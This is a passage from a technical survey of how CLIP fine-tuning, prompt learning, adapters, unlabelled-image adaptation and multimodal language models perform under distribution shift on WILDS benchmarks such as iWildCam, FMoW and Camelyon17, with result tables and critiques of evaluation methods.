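For ViT-B/16 on iWildCam, the OOD gains since 2022 are hard to tell from chance. FLYP's 95% confidence interval is ±1.2 points over five runs, and SAE-FT's standard deviation is 1.6 points over three. CAR-FT, StarFT and DiVE all score within 0.2 points of FLYP's 2022 result with averaging. SAE-FT scores one point higher, but Goyal and colleagues' FLYP paper also reports 38.1 for FLYP without averaging, apparently from a single run.

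The evidence of progress is stronger on FMoW. SAE-FT scores 42.8%, 1.5 points above FLYP, and the uncertainty is smaller, with a confidence interval of ±0.8 for FLYP and a standard deviation of 0.5 for SAE-FT. But the plain feature penalty also scores 42.8%, so this progress doesn't require a complicated method.

Using a larger model helps much more than any of these penalties. On iWildCam, FLYP with averaging gains 8.9 OOD points when the model changes from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14@336px, about six times DiVE's gain over plain FLYP.

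AutoFT has the highest OOD scores in the table on both datasets, and its lead on iWildCam is several times the usual spread between runs. Among methods that use no OOD labels, WiSE-FT and FLYP have the best iWildCam scores, at about 46. DiVE and SAE-FT might improve on that with ViT-L/14@336px, but their developers tested them on WILDS only with ViT-B/16. The SAE-FT paper also includes tests with SigLIP2, a much newer image-text model, but only on ImageNet, where SAE-FT beat weight averaging by 0.2 points under shift.

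## Prompt learning and adapters with few or no labels

FLYP updates all 149 million parameters of CLIP ViT-B/16. Lighter methods freeze CLIP's original weights and train a small set of added parameters. This saves memory and storage, and in principle makes the model less able to memorise a handful of labelled images.

*CoOp* replaces the words around each class name with learned vectors $v_1, \dots, v_M$. With $T$ as the frozen text encoder, the vector for class $c$ is

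$$
w_c = T(v_1, \dots, v_M, \text{name}_c).
$$

Training adjusts the $v_m$ to lower the cross-entropy loss on labelled images. All classes share these vectors, and the $w_c$ need to be computed only once after training.

*CoCoOp* makes the prompt depend on the image $x$. A small network $h$ takes the image's CLIP vector $u(x)$ and shifts each prompt vector, so $v_m(x) = v_m + h(u(x))$. A night photograph can then have a different prompt from a daytime one. However, the text encoder has to process every class name again for each image, which means 182 names per photograph on iWildCam.

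*CLIP-Adapter* works on the image side. It passes the image vector $u$ through a small network $A$ and mixes the output with the original:

$$
u' = (1-\rho)\,u + \rho\,A(u).
$$

*Low-rank updates* (LoRA) modify weights inside the encoder. For a $768 \times 768$ weight matrix $W$, rank-16 LoRA learns two thin matrices, $B$ with 16 columns and $A$ with 16 rows, and uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. This changes all 589,824 entries of $W$ but trains only 24,576 numbers. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W$ permanently, so the model runs as fast as before.

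| Method | What it trains | Trainable parameters | Share of CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 16 prompt vectors | 8,192 | 0.005% |
| CoCoOp | 4 prompt vectors and a small network | 35,360 | 0.02% |
| CLIP-Adapter | a small network on the image vector | 262,914 | 0.2% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | updates to the image encoder's attention matrices | about 1.2 million | 0.8% |

The CoOp and CoCoOp figures are for their usual settings, the LoRA figure assumes four matrices in each of 12 layers, and the CLIP-Adapter figure comes from the WildIng paper. A method with few trainable parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. CoOp has to backpropagate through the whole text encoder, whereas CLIP-Adapter can train on stored image vectors.

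Oh and colleagues found that a version of their method that trains a single layer was competitive with full fine-tuning, LP-FT and WiSE-FT on ImageNet. But CLIP's features suit ImageNet much better than camera-trap or satellite images.

### Learned prompts at new cameras and in later years

CoOp's gains carry over well to new cameras. In tests by Noda and colleagues, training on 16 photographs per species raised CoOp's accuracy on iWildCam to about 41% at both old and new cameras. Accuracy on FMoW also rose, from 20.1% to 38.0% on in-distribution images and from 22.6% to 39.5% on later ones. CoOp trains only a few thousand shared parameters, which can hardly store the background at each camera, and this may be why nearly all of the gain remains under the shift.

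These tests use half the classes of each dataset and measure plain accuracy, so the scores are not comparable with ordinary WILDS results. On iWildCam, Noda and colleagues trained IDPrompt, a related method, with one labelled image per class. It scored 12.4% on images from new cameras, below zero-shot CLIP's 14.7%.

Learned prompts can make it harder to detect that an animal belongs to none of the listed species. Noda and colleagues measured how often a model is more confident about a photograph of a listed class than about one of an unlisted class, where guessing would give 50%. CoOp raised this rate from 74.3% to 76.6% on their ImageNet test but lowered it from 76.4% to 71.4% on iWildCam, a dataset of camera-trap photographs. NegPrompt, which also learns prompts for what an image does not show, was the best of nine methods on the ImageNet test (81.0%) and the worst on iWildCam (57.6%).

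There is less evidence on CoCoOp. Chi and colleagues compared it with CoOp on DomainNet, training on five image styles and testing on the sixth. CoCoOp averaged 59.4% and CoOp 58.8%, against 57.1% for zero-shot CLIP. Their WILDS comparison included neither method, so it is unclear whether CoCoOp's image-dependent prompts help with images from a new camera.

### An adapter trained on another continent

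Training an adapter can leave CLIP less accurate than it was without one. Santamaria and colleagues trained a CLIP-Adapter, a small added layer, on Snapshot Serengeti, and it lowered CLIP's accuracy on Terra Incognita. The same happened with Long-CLIP and BioCLIP. Each pair of figures gives accuracy at Terra Incognita's training locations and at its new ones.

| Model | Zero-shot | Adapter trained on Serengeti | Adapter trained on Terra Incognita |
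|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 39.1 / 34.7 | 27.5 / 16.2 | 79.5 / 69.1 |
| Long-CLIP | 42.4 / 37.6 | 30.4 / 18.7 | 79.1 / 69.2 |
| BioCLIP | 21.1 / 14.5 | 14.2 / 8.6 | 77.1 / 63.5 |

The drop is well outside chance variation, since the Serengeti figures are averages over 100 random seeds, with standard deviations of 1.5 to 3.4 points. The adapters did learn, scoring between 80% and 85% on other Serengeti photographs.

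Santamaria and colleagues conclude that adapters become highly specific to the region they train on. The mixing formula suggests how this happens. Whether the model prefers class $a$ to class $b$ depends on the sign of

$$
u'\cdot(w_a - w_b) = (1-\rho)\,u\cdot(w_a-w_b) + \rho\,A(u)\cdot(w_a-w_b).
$$

The training loss involves only the 46 Serengeti classes, so it trains $A$ to separate animals such as zebras and wildebeest. It does not constrain the second term when $a$ is a coyote and $b$ a bobcat. Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of a coyote a similarity of 0.27 to "coyote" and 0.25 to "bobcat", while the adapter's output has similarities of 0.10 and 0.16. With $\rho = 0.5$, the mixed scores are 0.185 and 0.205, and the prediction changes to "bobcat". CLIP's margins between similar animals are often small, so a modest error from the adapter can reverse them.

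A smaller $\rho$ would reduce the harm, but someone tuning $\rho$ on validation images from the Serengeti would have no reason to choose a smaller value, because the adapter helps on those images.

The number of trainable parameters poorly predicts this risk. WildCLIP retrained CLIP's whole image encoder on the same photographs and still scored slightly higher than zero-shot CLIP on Terra Incognita, though it fit the Serengeti data less closely. WildIng's small network also avoids the damage, perhaps because it does not change the image vector.

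The contrast with CoOp is probably due more to the test than to the method. Noda and colleagues trained on photographs from many cameras and tested on the same species, whereas Santamaria and colleagues changed both the continent and most of the species between training and testing. Testing the Serengeti adapter on another African savanna with the same animals would show how much of the harm comes from new scenery and how much from new species names.

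### Adapting from 16 unlabelled images

A newly installed camera will soon produce photographs, but they won't have labels. Two related methods use 16 unlabeled images from each new domain to adapt the model once, before it classifies the rest.

This setting gives the model more information than ordinary OOD testing does, because it supplies a set of images known to come from the same test domain. On iWildCam this could help a lot. Each camera photographs only a few kinds of animals, so 16 photographs may show much of the local species list as well as the background and lighting. Using this information is fair, since an ecologist would have it, but the scores shouldn't be ranked with those of FLYP or WiSE-FT.

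*VDPG* (Visual Domain Prompt Generator) comes from Chi, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation*. Its "prompt" is a set of vectors that describe the new domain, and it involves no text. Frozen CLIP first turns the 16 images into feature vectors $E$, many per image. The method also has a *knowledge bank* $K$, a list of learned vectors (100 for iWildCam) that all the training cameras share. An attention layer uses the bank to look up relevant information in each image:

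$$
P = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(K W_Q)(E W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{h}}\right) E W_V ,
$$

where the $W$ matrices are learned and $h$ is the length of the vectors they produce. Averaging $P$ over the 16 images gives the domain prompt. A second module then combines this prompt with the CLIP features of each later image and predicts the class. Adaptation needs no gradient steps and no access to CLIP's weights.

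Training simulates this situation. Each step picks one training camera, computes a prompt from 16 of its images without using their labels, and measures the loss on 48 other images from the same camera. A second loss keeps the vectors in the bank different from one another, and a third makes prompts similar within a camera and different between cameras.

On iWildCam with ViT-L/14, the domain prompt improved OOD performance only with rehearsal. A model with the second module but no domain prompt scored 39.6 OOD. Adding the prompt generator and the bank with ordinary training lowered this to 32.4, and rehearsal raised it to 43.6. The two extra losses raised it to 45.5, and pretraining the generator on WILDS's additional unlabelled images raised it to 46.5.

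*L2C* (Learning to Complement), from the 2025 paper by Chi and colleagues, addresses a weakness of VDPG, which can't recover anything that CLIP's features leave out. It works as follows:

1. Before training, it chooses templates that spread the class vectors apart. During training, two learned matrices refine these vectors.
2. A side network of one to six transformer layers reads the image directly. Its output passes through a filter that gives less weight to whatever resembles CLIP's own output, and L2C adds the result to CLIP's features.
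3. To describe a new domain, the side network processes all 16 images together as one long sequence and summarises them in a single vector. L2C uses this vector to look up related information from the training domains in a small learned memory.
4. The resulting prompt adjusts both the image features and the class vectors, and the model picks the class that matches best.

VDPG and L2C both train many more parameters than CoOp. With ViT-B/16, VDPG trains 32.1 million parameters, about a fifth as many as CLIP contains. L2C trains 13.8 million on Camelyon17 and PovertyMap, 27.9 million on iWildCam and 49.2 million on FMoW.

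The table gives their OOD scores beside those of earlier methods that adapt convolutional networks. PovertyMap's score is the lower of the urban and rural correlations.

| Method | Encoder | Uses images from the new domain? | iWildCam, macro F1 | Camelyon17, accuracy | FMoW, worst region | PovertyMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First WILDS baseline | convolutional | no | 31.0 | 70.3 | 32.3 | 0.45 |
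| ARM-BN | convolutional | yes | 23.7 | 87.2 | 24.6 | 0.49 |
| Meta-DMoE | convolutional | yes | 34.0 | 91.4 | 35.4 | 0.51 |
| MABN | convolutional | yes | 38.3 | 92.4 | 36.6 | 0.56 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | ViT-B/16 | no | 9.7 | 50.1 | 14.5 | 0.27 |
| VDPG | ViT-B/16 | yes | 30.1 | 93.2 | 37.8 | 0.38 |
| L2C | ViT-B/16 | yes | 35.2 | 94.2 | 40.9 | 0.50 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | ViT-L/14 | no | 1.0 | 64.2 | 13.3 | 0.35 |
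| FLYP | ViT-L/14 | no | 41.9 | – | 46.0 | – |
| VDPG | ViT-L/14 | yes | 46.5 | 96.0 | 46.4 | 0.51 |
| L2C | ViT-L/14 | yes | 48.6 | 96.1 | 46.7 | 0.56 |

The zero-shot score of 1.0 on iWildCam comes from prompting with bare class names, but Wortsman and colleagues measured 15.5 with a closely related model.

Unlabelled images seem to help most on Camelyon17. ARM-BN does little more than normalise the network's features with statistics from the new images, yet it scores 17 points above the first baseline. That makes sense if images from different hospitals differ mainly in colour, which is visible without labels.

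L2C shows little clear benefit on iWildCam with ViT-B/16. It scores 35.2, about the same as the 35.0 that Goyal and colleagues got from full fine-tuning without any images from the new cameras. *Proposal2Adapter* (2026) reports 35.21 from its own run of that baseline. MABN also beats L2C on iWildCam with an ordinary convolutional network.

The adaptive methods do better with ViT-L/14. On iWildCam, VDPG leads FLYP by 4.6 points, but the lead shrinks to half a point when FLYP's weights are averaged with the zero-shot model's, which raises FLYP's score to 46.0. Chi and colleagues also tuned VDPG's sampling settings on OOD validation images, which FLYP's developers did not do. On FMoW, all three methods are within 0.7 points of one another in the worst region, and FLYP has the highest average accuracy.

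L2C's ablations estimate more directly how much the unlabelled images contribute. With ViT-B/16 and no domain prompt, L2C scored 33.2 on iWildCam and 36.0% on FMoW. The prompt and the rehearsal together added 2.0 and 4.9 points, respectively.

*Proposal2Adapter* computes low-rank updates from the individual unlabelled images and combines them. It reaches 39.2 on iWildCam with ViT-B/16, about 4 points above both L2C and full fine-tuning, so the extra information does seem to help on this dataset. On FMoW, it scores 46.5% in the worst region, below another low-rank method, DA-MergeLoRA.

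In practice, the result will also depend on which 16 images one uses. A new camera's first 16 photographs could all come from one or two bursts, which would represent the site less well than 16 photographs taken over several months.

### Training on a few thousand labels

When only a few ImageNet labels are available, it is often best not to use them. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on frozen ViT-B/16 encoders with small labelled sets, including 1,370 to 25,931 photographs for iWildCam and 3,000 to 30,000 patches for Camelyon17. The table averages results over three training set sizes. For the two WILDS datasets, it reports mean per-class accuracy, and the OOD images come from the validation cameras in iWildCam and the validation hospital in Camelyon17.

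| Encoder and classifier | ImageNet, OOD | iWildCam, OOD | Camelyon17, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 57.4 | 16.8 | 51.6 |
| CLIP, trained classifier | 27.5 | 19.1 | 77.3 |
| DINO, trained classifier | 22.0 | 19.8 | 84.3 |
| MSN, trained classifier | 22.8 | 19.7 | 78.8 |

On ImageNet's shifted versions, zero-shot CLIP scores about 30 points higher than the same encoder with a classifier trained on a few labels, but on Camelyon17 it scores 26 points lower.

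CLIP is also not clearly the best encoder on the WILDS datasets Camelyon17 and iWildCam. On ImageNet's shifted versions, it beats DINO and MSN, which learned from ImageNet photographs without text. But DINO is 7 points ahead of CLIP on Camelyon17. DINO also leads on iWildCam, but by less than a point, which is too little to recommend one over the other. A larger pretraining set didn't reliably help ordinary supervised models either. On both WILDS datasets, a model trained on the 21,000-class version of ImageNet did worse out of distribution than one trained on the 1,000-class version.

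Vogt-Lowell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Domain Generalization*, reached a more favourable verdict on CLIP. They fully fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 and an image-only ViT-B/32 on random fractions of the WILDS training sets:

| Share of labels used | iWildCam, OOD macro F1: image-only | iWildCam, OOD macro F1: CLIP | FMoW, OOD average accuracy: image-only | FMoW, OOD average accuracy: CLIP |
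|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9.7 | 18.2 | 24.3 | 37.9 |
| 10% | 13.5 | 22.1 | 37.6 | 45.2 |
| 30% | 18.9 | 24.6 | 43.4 | 49.9 |
| 100% | 19.9 | 25.4 | 49.2 | 55.6 |

On iWildCam, CLIP with a tenth of the labels does better on images from new cameras than the image-only model with all of them. The two studies don't really contradict each other, because their setups differ. Singh and colleagues froze the encoders for this comparison and used strong image-only models. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues trained the encoders too, and don't make clear how their image-only model was pretrained. They also chose learning rates by OOD performance, which inflates all their scores.

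Labelling more images from the same cameras soon stops improving performance on new cameras. Going from 30% to 100% of the iWildCam labels raised CLIP's in-distribution score by 7 points but its out-of-distribution score by less than 1. A team with a fixed labelling budget would probably do better to spread it over more cameras.

Full fine-tuning of CLIP beat a linear probe by 7 points out of distribution, even with only 3% of the FMoW labels (about 2,300 images).

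Robust fine-tuning methods are less dependable than their ImageNet results suggest. Singh and colleagues applied LP-FT, model soups and WiSE-FT to CLIP ViT-B/16. Soups and WiSE-FT improved robustness on ImageNet at every training set size, but only WiSE-FT did so on iWildCam. With 12,973 photographs, it scored 31.6 OOD, against 23.9 for LP-FT and 22.7 for a soup of up to nine models.

WiSE-FT's lead is surprising because Goyal and colleagues found no benefit from averaging the same model on iWildCam. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Per-class accuracy is the share of a species' photographs that the model identifies correctly. Unlike macro F1, it hardly penalises a model for naming a rare species too often. Zero-shot CLIP makes many such false identifications, so averaging it with the fine-tuned model could look much better on per-class accuracy than on macro F1.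 Scoring Singh and colleagues' models by macro F1 would show whether this is the case.

WiSE-FT's apparent win on Camelyon17, with 86.8% to 88.9% OOD accuracy from the small training sets, is a result for plain fine-tuning, because Singh and colleagues selected $\alpha$ on ID validation data there and arrived at $\alpha = 1$. At the usual $\alpha = 0.5$, OOD accuracy averaged 60.0%, because the fine-tuned weights were averaged with those of a model that does no better than guessing. LP-FT did worse than plain fine-tuning at every training set size, and its accuracy fell as labels were added, even on ID patches (from 87.6% to 76.1%). A shift between hospitals can't explain the drop on ID patches, so poor training settings are the likelier reason.

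## Multimodal language models as image classifiers

A *multimodal language model*, such as GPT-4o, Gemini or Qwen3-VL, takes images as well as text and answers in text. A typical one consists of an image encoder (often CLIP's), a language model, and a small *projector* network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process alongside words. Users can describe a task in ordinary sentences and add a few labelled photographs, without training the model further. But each answer on a classification benchmark must be exactly one of its classes, so researchers have to convert the model's text into a class, and their choice of method can change the score by tens of points.

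### Turning text into a class

Researchers mostly use four procedures:

- **Class list.** The prompt names every class and asks for one of them. This is closest to what CLIP and trained classifiers do.
- **Multiple choice.** The prompt names the correct class and a few wrong ones, usually three.
- **Free answer.** The prompt names no classes. A program then searches the answer for a class name, or picks the class name whose text vector is nearest to the answer's.
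- **Label likelihood.** A program computes how probable each class name is as the model's answer and picks the most probable.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave GPT-4o the same 625 ImageNet photographs with different options:

| Options in the prompt | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct class and three random ones | 99.6 |
| Correct class and three that a trained classifier tends to confuse with it | 90.7 |
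| All 1,000 classes | 74.7 |

When given a long list of class names, models sometimes reply with a name that isn't on it. On a larger set of 31,250 photographs, GPT-4o did this 5.3% of the time, Qwen3-VL 10.5% and LLaVA-OneVision 26.8%. Earlier studies counted such replies as errors. When Kisel and colleagues instead replaced each one with the nearest class name, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 43.4% to 52.7%, while GPT-4o's rose by only a point. Letting the models answer freely raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy further, to 62.0%, but lowered GPT-4o's to 70.9%, so the choice of procedure also affects which model looks better. *Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning* (2025) numbers its 19 land-cover classes and asks Gemini 2.5 for only the numbers, which makes answers easier to match.

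Errors in the benchmark's labels also affect measured accuracy. After Kisel and colleagues relabelled the photographs, accuracy rose by 6.0 points for GPT-4o and by 3.0 points for SigLIP 2, a CLIP-like model. The best classifier trained on ImageNet did not improve, presumably because it had learned ImageNet's labelling conventions. iWildCam and FMoW also contain doubtful labels, which may similarly disadvantage models that were not trained on those datasets.

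Label likelihood avoids off-list answers altogether. If the name of class $c$ consists of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$, and $x$ is the image together with the prompt, then

$$
\log p(c \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p(t_j \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}).
$$

Long names tend to get lower totals, because every token adds a negative number. Familiar names get higher ones, whatever the picture shows. One correction therefore takes into account how probable the name is without the image:

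$$
s(c) = \tau \log p(c \mid x) + (1-\tau)\log p(c \mid \text{prompt alone}).
$$

With $\tau$ above 1, the second term counts against names that are likely for any picture. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) found in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* that LLaVA-1.5-7B named 22.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly when it answered freely. Likelihood scoring raised this to about 35%, and a correction of this kind raised it to 47.6%. The drawback is that the program has to score every class name for every image, or 182 names for each iWildCam photograph.

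### Four options against 182 species

Suppose a model always mistakes one species for the same lookalike. With all 182 iWildCam classes in the prompt, its accuracy on that species is zero. In a four-option test with three wrong options chosen at random, the lookalike appears only $3/181 = 1.7\%$ of the time, so the same model could score 98% on that species.

No simple formula converts one score into the other. If GPT-4o's 99.6% came from an equal and independent chance of falling for each wrong option, its accuracy with 999 wrong options would be

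$$
0.9962^{999/3} \approx 0.28 .
$$

The measured figure is 74.7%, because the errors are concentrated on a few similar classes. Converting a four-option score to full-list accuracy would require knowing which species the model confuses, which means testing it on the full list. iWildCam also uses macro F1, not accuracy, as its main metric. A score of 90% on four options therefore can't show whether a model is better or worse than a fine-tuned CLIP with a macro F1 of 46.

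### GPT-4V in 2023

Han, Zhou and colleagues (2023) published the first quantitative study of a multimodal language model under distribution shift, *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* They listed the classes in the prompt and asked for an answer, a confidence score and a reason. Because OpenAI limited daily requests, they tested only 1,800 randomly chosen images per dataset. The table gives accuracies.

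| Dataset | CLIP ViT-B/16 | LLaVA-1.5-13B | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 16.1 | 14.7 | 23.8 | 27.1 |
| Terra Incognita, 10 classes | 21.4 | 48.8 | 45.9 | 51.9 |
| iWildCam | 6.4 | 1.4 | 26.5 | 34.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 49.7 | 50.8 | 51.3 | 53.2 |

GPT-4V and Gemini were far more accurate than CLIP on camera-trap images and moderately more accurate on satellite images. On Terra Incognita, Gemini roughly matched classifiers trained on the dataset's other locations. For those classifiers, Han and colleagues list accuracies of 47.8% with ordinary training and 52.9% with the best specialised method.

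These are not WILDS scores, because Han and colleagues sampled from all domains together and didn't separate old cameras from new ones or early satellite images from late ones. They also left failed requests out of the accuracies, although this makes little difference (counting Gemini's 50 failures on iWildCam as errors would lower its score by one point). They list 323 classes and 206 locations for iWildCam, but WILDS has 323 cameras and 182 classes, so they may have swapped the two numbers.

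On tissue patches, all four models performed at about chance. However, when Han and colleagues tested images that CLIP had misclassified, GPT-4V correctly labelled all 157 of the Camelyon17 patches it answered. They count such results as evidence of robustness, but a likelier explanation is that CLIP gave nearly every patch one label and GPT-4V gave nearly every patch the other. Each model would then be right about half the time, and GPT-4V would be right on every patch CLIP got wrong without recognising any tumours.

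### Why early models classified worse than their own encoders

LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP ViT-L/14@336px as its image encoder, which by itself classifies 74.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 27 points lower than the encoder, even with corrected likelihood scoring. GPT-4 Turbo reached 60.6% with the class list in the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the language model loses the visual information. A linear probe on LLaVA's last layer reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for one on CLIP's features. The last layer therefore still contained most of the information, but the model didn't use it to name the image correctly.

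The main cause seems to be how often each class name appeared in LLaVA's training data. LLaVA's accuracy was 82.7% on ImageNet classes whose names appeared more than 10,000 times, but 3.0% on those whose names appeared fewer than ten times. CLIP's accuracy on the same classes had no relation to these counts, so the rare classes weren't simply harder to recognise.

Zhang and colleagues closed the gap by training only LLaVA's projector on ImageNet's labels, which raised its accuracy to 85.7%, level with the linear probe on CLIP. Captions also worked as training data. On a test of 102 kinds of flower, LLaVA reached 92.0% after training on captions that mentioned the flower's name, compared with 97.6% after training on plain labels. Training on ImageNet alone made LLaVA worse at answering other questions about the pictured objects, but mixing in its original training data prevented this.

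None of these tests involved a distribution shift, but they suggest why LLaVA performed very poorly on iWildCam in Han and colleagues' study and well on Terra Incognita, where the model chooses from a short list of animals with familiar names. A language model may fail to name an obscure rodent even if its image encoder can distinguish that rodent from others.

### Examples in the prompt

A prompt can also include labelled images before the one to classify. This is called *in-context learning*, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. Han and colleagues gave GPT-4V one normal patch and one tumour patch from one Camelyon17 hospital, then asked it to classify patches from another. Accuracy improved by 3.7%.

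With longer prompts the gains are much larger. Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, used up to about 2,000 examples:

| Dataset | Test images | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, best | Gemini 1.5 Pro, no examples | Gemini 1.5 Pro, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 100 | 77.0 | 90.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Terra Incognita, 9 species | 270 | 29.3 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 66.7 |
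| EuroSAT | 300 | 55.4 | 84.2 | 36.2 | 74.2 |

The "best" columns give the highest score across all the numbers of examples tried, so they somewhat overstate accuracy. The Camelyon17 scores are also uncertain by 6 to 9 points either way, because the test had only 100 patches. GPT-4o's accuracy often fell with the first few examples and recovered only with many more. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, did not improve with examples.

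Accuracy also rose when Jiang and colleagues put 50 Terra Incognita photographs in one request to Gemini, without any labelled examples. To find out why, they introduced the changes one at a time. Including 49 unlabelled photographs of a single species raised accuracy by 3.0 points, using a mixture of species added 3.5, and attaching the model's own guesses as labels added another 5.5. VDPG and L2C use unlabelled images from a new camera for a similar purpose, but they need a training phase first.

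Classifying several photographs in one request also makes long prompts affordable. With 810 examples in the prompt, classifying one Terra Incognita photograph cost $1.84 by itself and $0.04 in a batch of 50. But eight examples for each of iWildCam's 182 classes would take 1,456 images, and some species have fewer than eight photographs.

*Leveraging Foundation Models for Data-Limited Ecological Applications* (Doherty et al., 2024) tests whether models can identify leafy spurge, an invasive weed, in drone images of North American land. With eight examples per class in its prompt, GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for a DINOv2 model fine-tuned on the full dataset. GPT-4o scored 10 points higher than the best GPT-4 Turbo result, though the two models came out only months apart.

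*In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images* (2024) reports that GPT-4V, given examples in its prompt, scored 88.3% on lymph-node patches from PatchCamelyon, compared with 92.7% for the pathology model Virchow. In 2024, examples therefore brought general models fairly close to specialized ones on tasks with very few classes.

### Camera traps in 2026

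The most careful recent comparison, *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues, September 2026), covers only small models that could run on a device in the field without an internet connection. It tested Qwen3-VL with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma3 with 4 billion on 200 camera-trap photographs and 200 clear photographs from iNaturalist. The prompt listed all 96 candidate species.

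| Model | Clear photographs | Camera-trap photographs |
|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP | 89.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 56.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 36.7 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 39.2 | 22.8 |
| Gemma3 4B | 30.5 | 18.2 |

BioCLIP's scores are for images cropped around the animal, while the other models' scores are averages over three ways of showing the animal. On cropped camera-trap images alone, the best language model scored 32.0%. BioCLIP's 71.0% is far above its 21.1% on Terra Incognita, so these figures depend heavily on the choice of photographs and names.

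Zhou and colleagues point out that BioCLIP and Qwen3-VL 8B lose similar amounts of accuracy on camera-trap images, 18 and 22 points respectively. They conclude that poor image quality causes the drop, rather than a weakness of general models. But Qwen3-VL 8B loses 39% of its correct answers, compared with 20% for BioCLIP.

BioCLIP leads partly because it always picks a listed species, whereas Qwen3-VL 2B gave no usable answer to 48.7% of the camera-trap questions, and each of these counted as an error. When the prompt listed no species, between 5.9% and 9.6% of all responses from the language models named species that don't exist. The language models also ran with compressed weights, as they would on a small device, which may have lowered their scores.

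For larger models, *Advancing Biodiversity Monitoring by Integrating Multimodal AI Models into Camera Trap Workflow* (Alencar, Cunha and dos Santos, 2026) reports 75.9% zero-shot species accuracy on Snapshot Serengeti for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. This evidence is older than the paper's April 2026 publication date suggests, because the journal received the manuscript a year earlier.

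Trained classifiers have also improved. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (November 2026) reported 90.1% species accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.902 for DeepFaune-SSA on 27,678 images from datasets it had not trained on. Accuracy hardly differed between desert, savanna and woodland. An ecologist could do without a regional classifier only if a general model came close to these scores on the same images, and nobody seems to have run that comparison.

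### Land use in 2026

*Unlocking Multi-Spectral Data for Multi-Modal Models with Guided Inputs and Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (April 2026) tests Gemini on EuroSAT's ten classes without giving it examples. Gemini scored 66.3% on ordinary colour images. Adding the satellite's other spectral bands raised the score to 69.1%, and more guidance with step-by-step reasoning raised it to 72.7%.

Even the score from colour images is higher than the 51% to 54% that Wang, Prabha and colleagues measured for SkyCLIP, but well below the 99% of a fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16. EuroSAT has no split by year or region, so none of these figures measures robustness to a distribution shift. FMoW has such a split, but there seems to be no published score on it from a 2026 language model.

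### Tissue images in 2026

*EviPathBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 63.5%, on a four-option test of tissue patches from July 2026, where guessing would give 25%. Language models specialised for pathology did worse than guessing, with Patho-R1 scoring 20% to 22% and Quilt-LLaVA about 7%. A score of 7% is too low to come from random choice, so Quilt-LLaVA may have given answers that the scoring program couldn't match to an option.

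Small changes in the input have large effects on accuracy in pathology. A microscope slide is far too big for one image, so researchers must choose which parts to show and at what magnification. *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* (2025) showed GPT-5 separate patches, and it identified the cancer type correctly in 15.5% of cases on TCGA, a collection of tumour slides. Letting GPT-5 decide where to look raised this to 32.3%. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) got 43.9% from GPT-5 just by changing how the patches were presented, though this figure is probably a little high because it comes from the best of many settings. A language model's low score on slides may therefore be due more to the input than to the model.

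*DALPHIN* (May 2026) uses slides from several medical centres, which makes it the closest of these tests to Camelyon17. One of its questions is whether the tissue contains a neoplasm (an abnormal growth).

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.987 | 0.871 | 0.925 |
| GPT-5 | 0.759 | 0.951 | 0.844 |

Gemini has a higher F1 than GPT-5, but it wrongly reported a neoplasm in half of the cases without one, compared with about 13% for GPT-5, which missed more neoplasms. Gemini's figures imply that about 77% of the cases were neoplasms, so always answering "neoplasm" would give an F1 of 0.87, higher than GPT-5's. The ranking also depends on the mix of cases. If half of the cases were neoplasms, the same balance as in Camelyon17, the same error rates would give GPT-5 an accuracy of 81% and Gemini 74%.

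Newer models haven't always done much better. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 71.7% on BreakHis, a set of breast tissue images, and GPT-4o scored 71.5%. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) reports that general models did better than pathology models, but at judging how similar tissue images are rather than at detecting tumours.

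### The missing WILDS scores

No leading model from 2026 appears to have a published score on the official test sets of iWildCam, FMoW or Camelyon17. The closest results, from Han and colleagues, are for models that are now three years old, and even the newest models in the 2026 tests are no longer the leading ones. How well current language models handle these shifts is therefore unknown.

Testing a multimodal model on iWildCam's OOD test set would be fairly cheap. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $0.0037 per Terra Incognita photograph with no examples in the prompt. At that price, all 42,791 photographs in the iWildCam set would cost about $160, plus the cost of a longer species list in the prompt. A comparable test would put all 182 classes in the prompt, include the empty frames, map off-list answers to the nearest class and report macro F1. A high score would still need careful interpretation,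 because the companies don't disclose what their models trained on.

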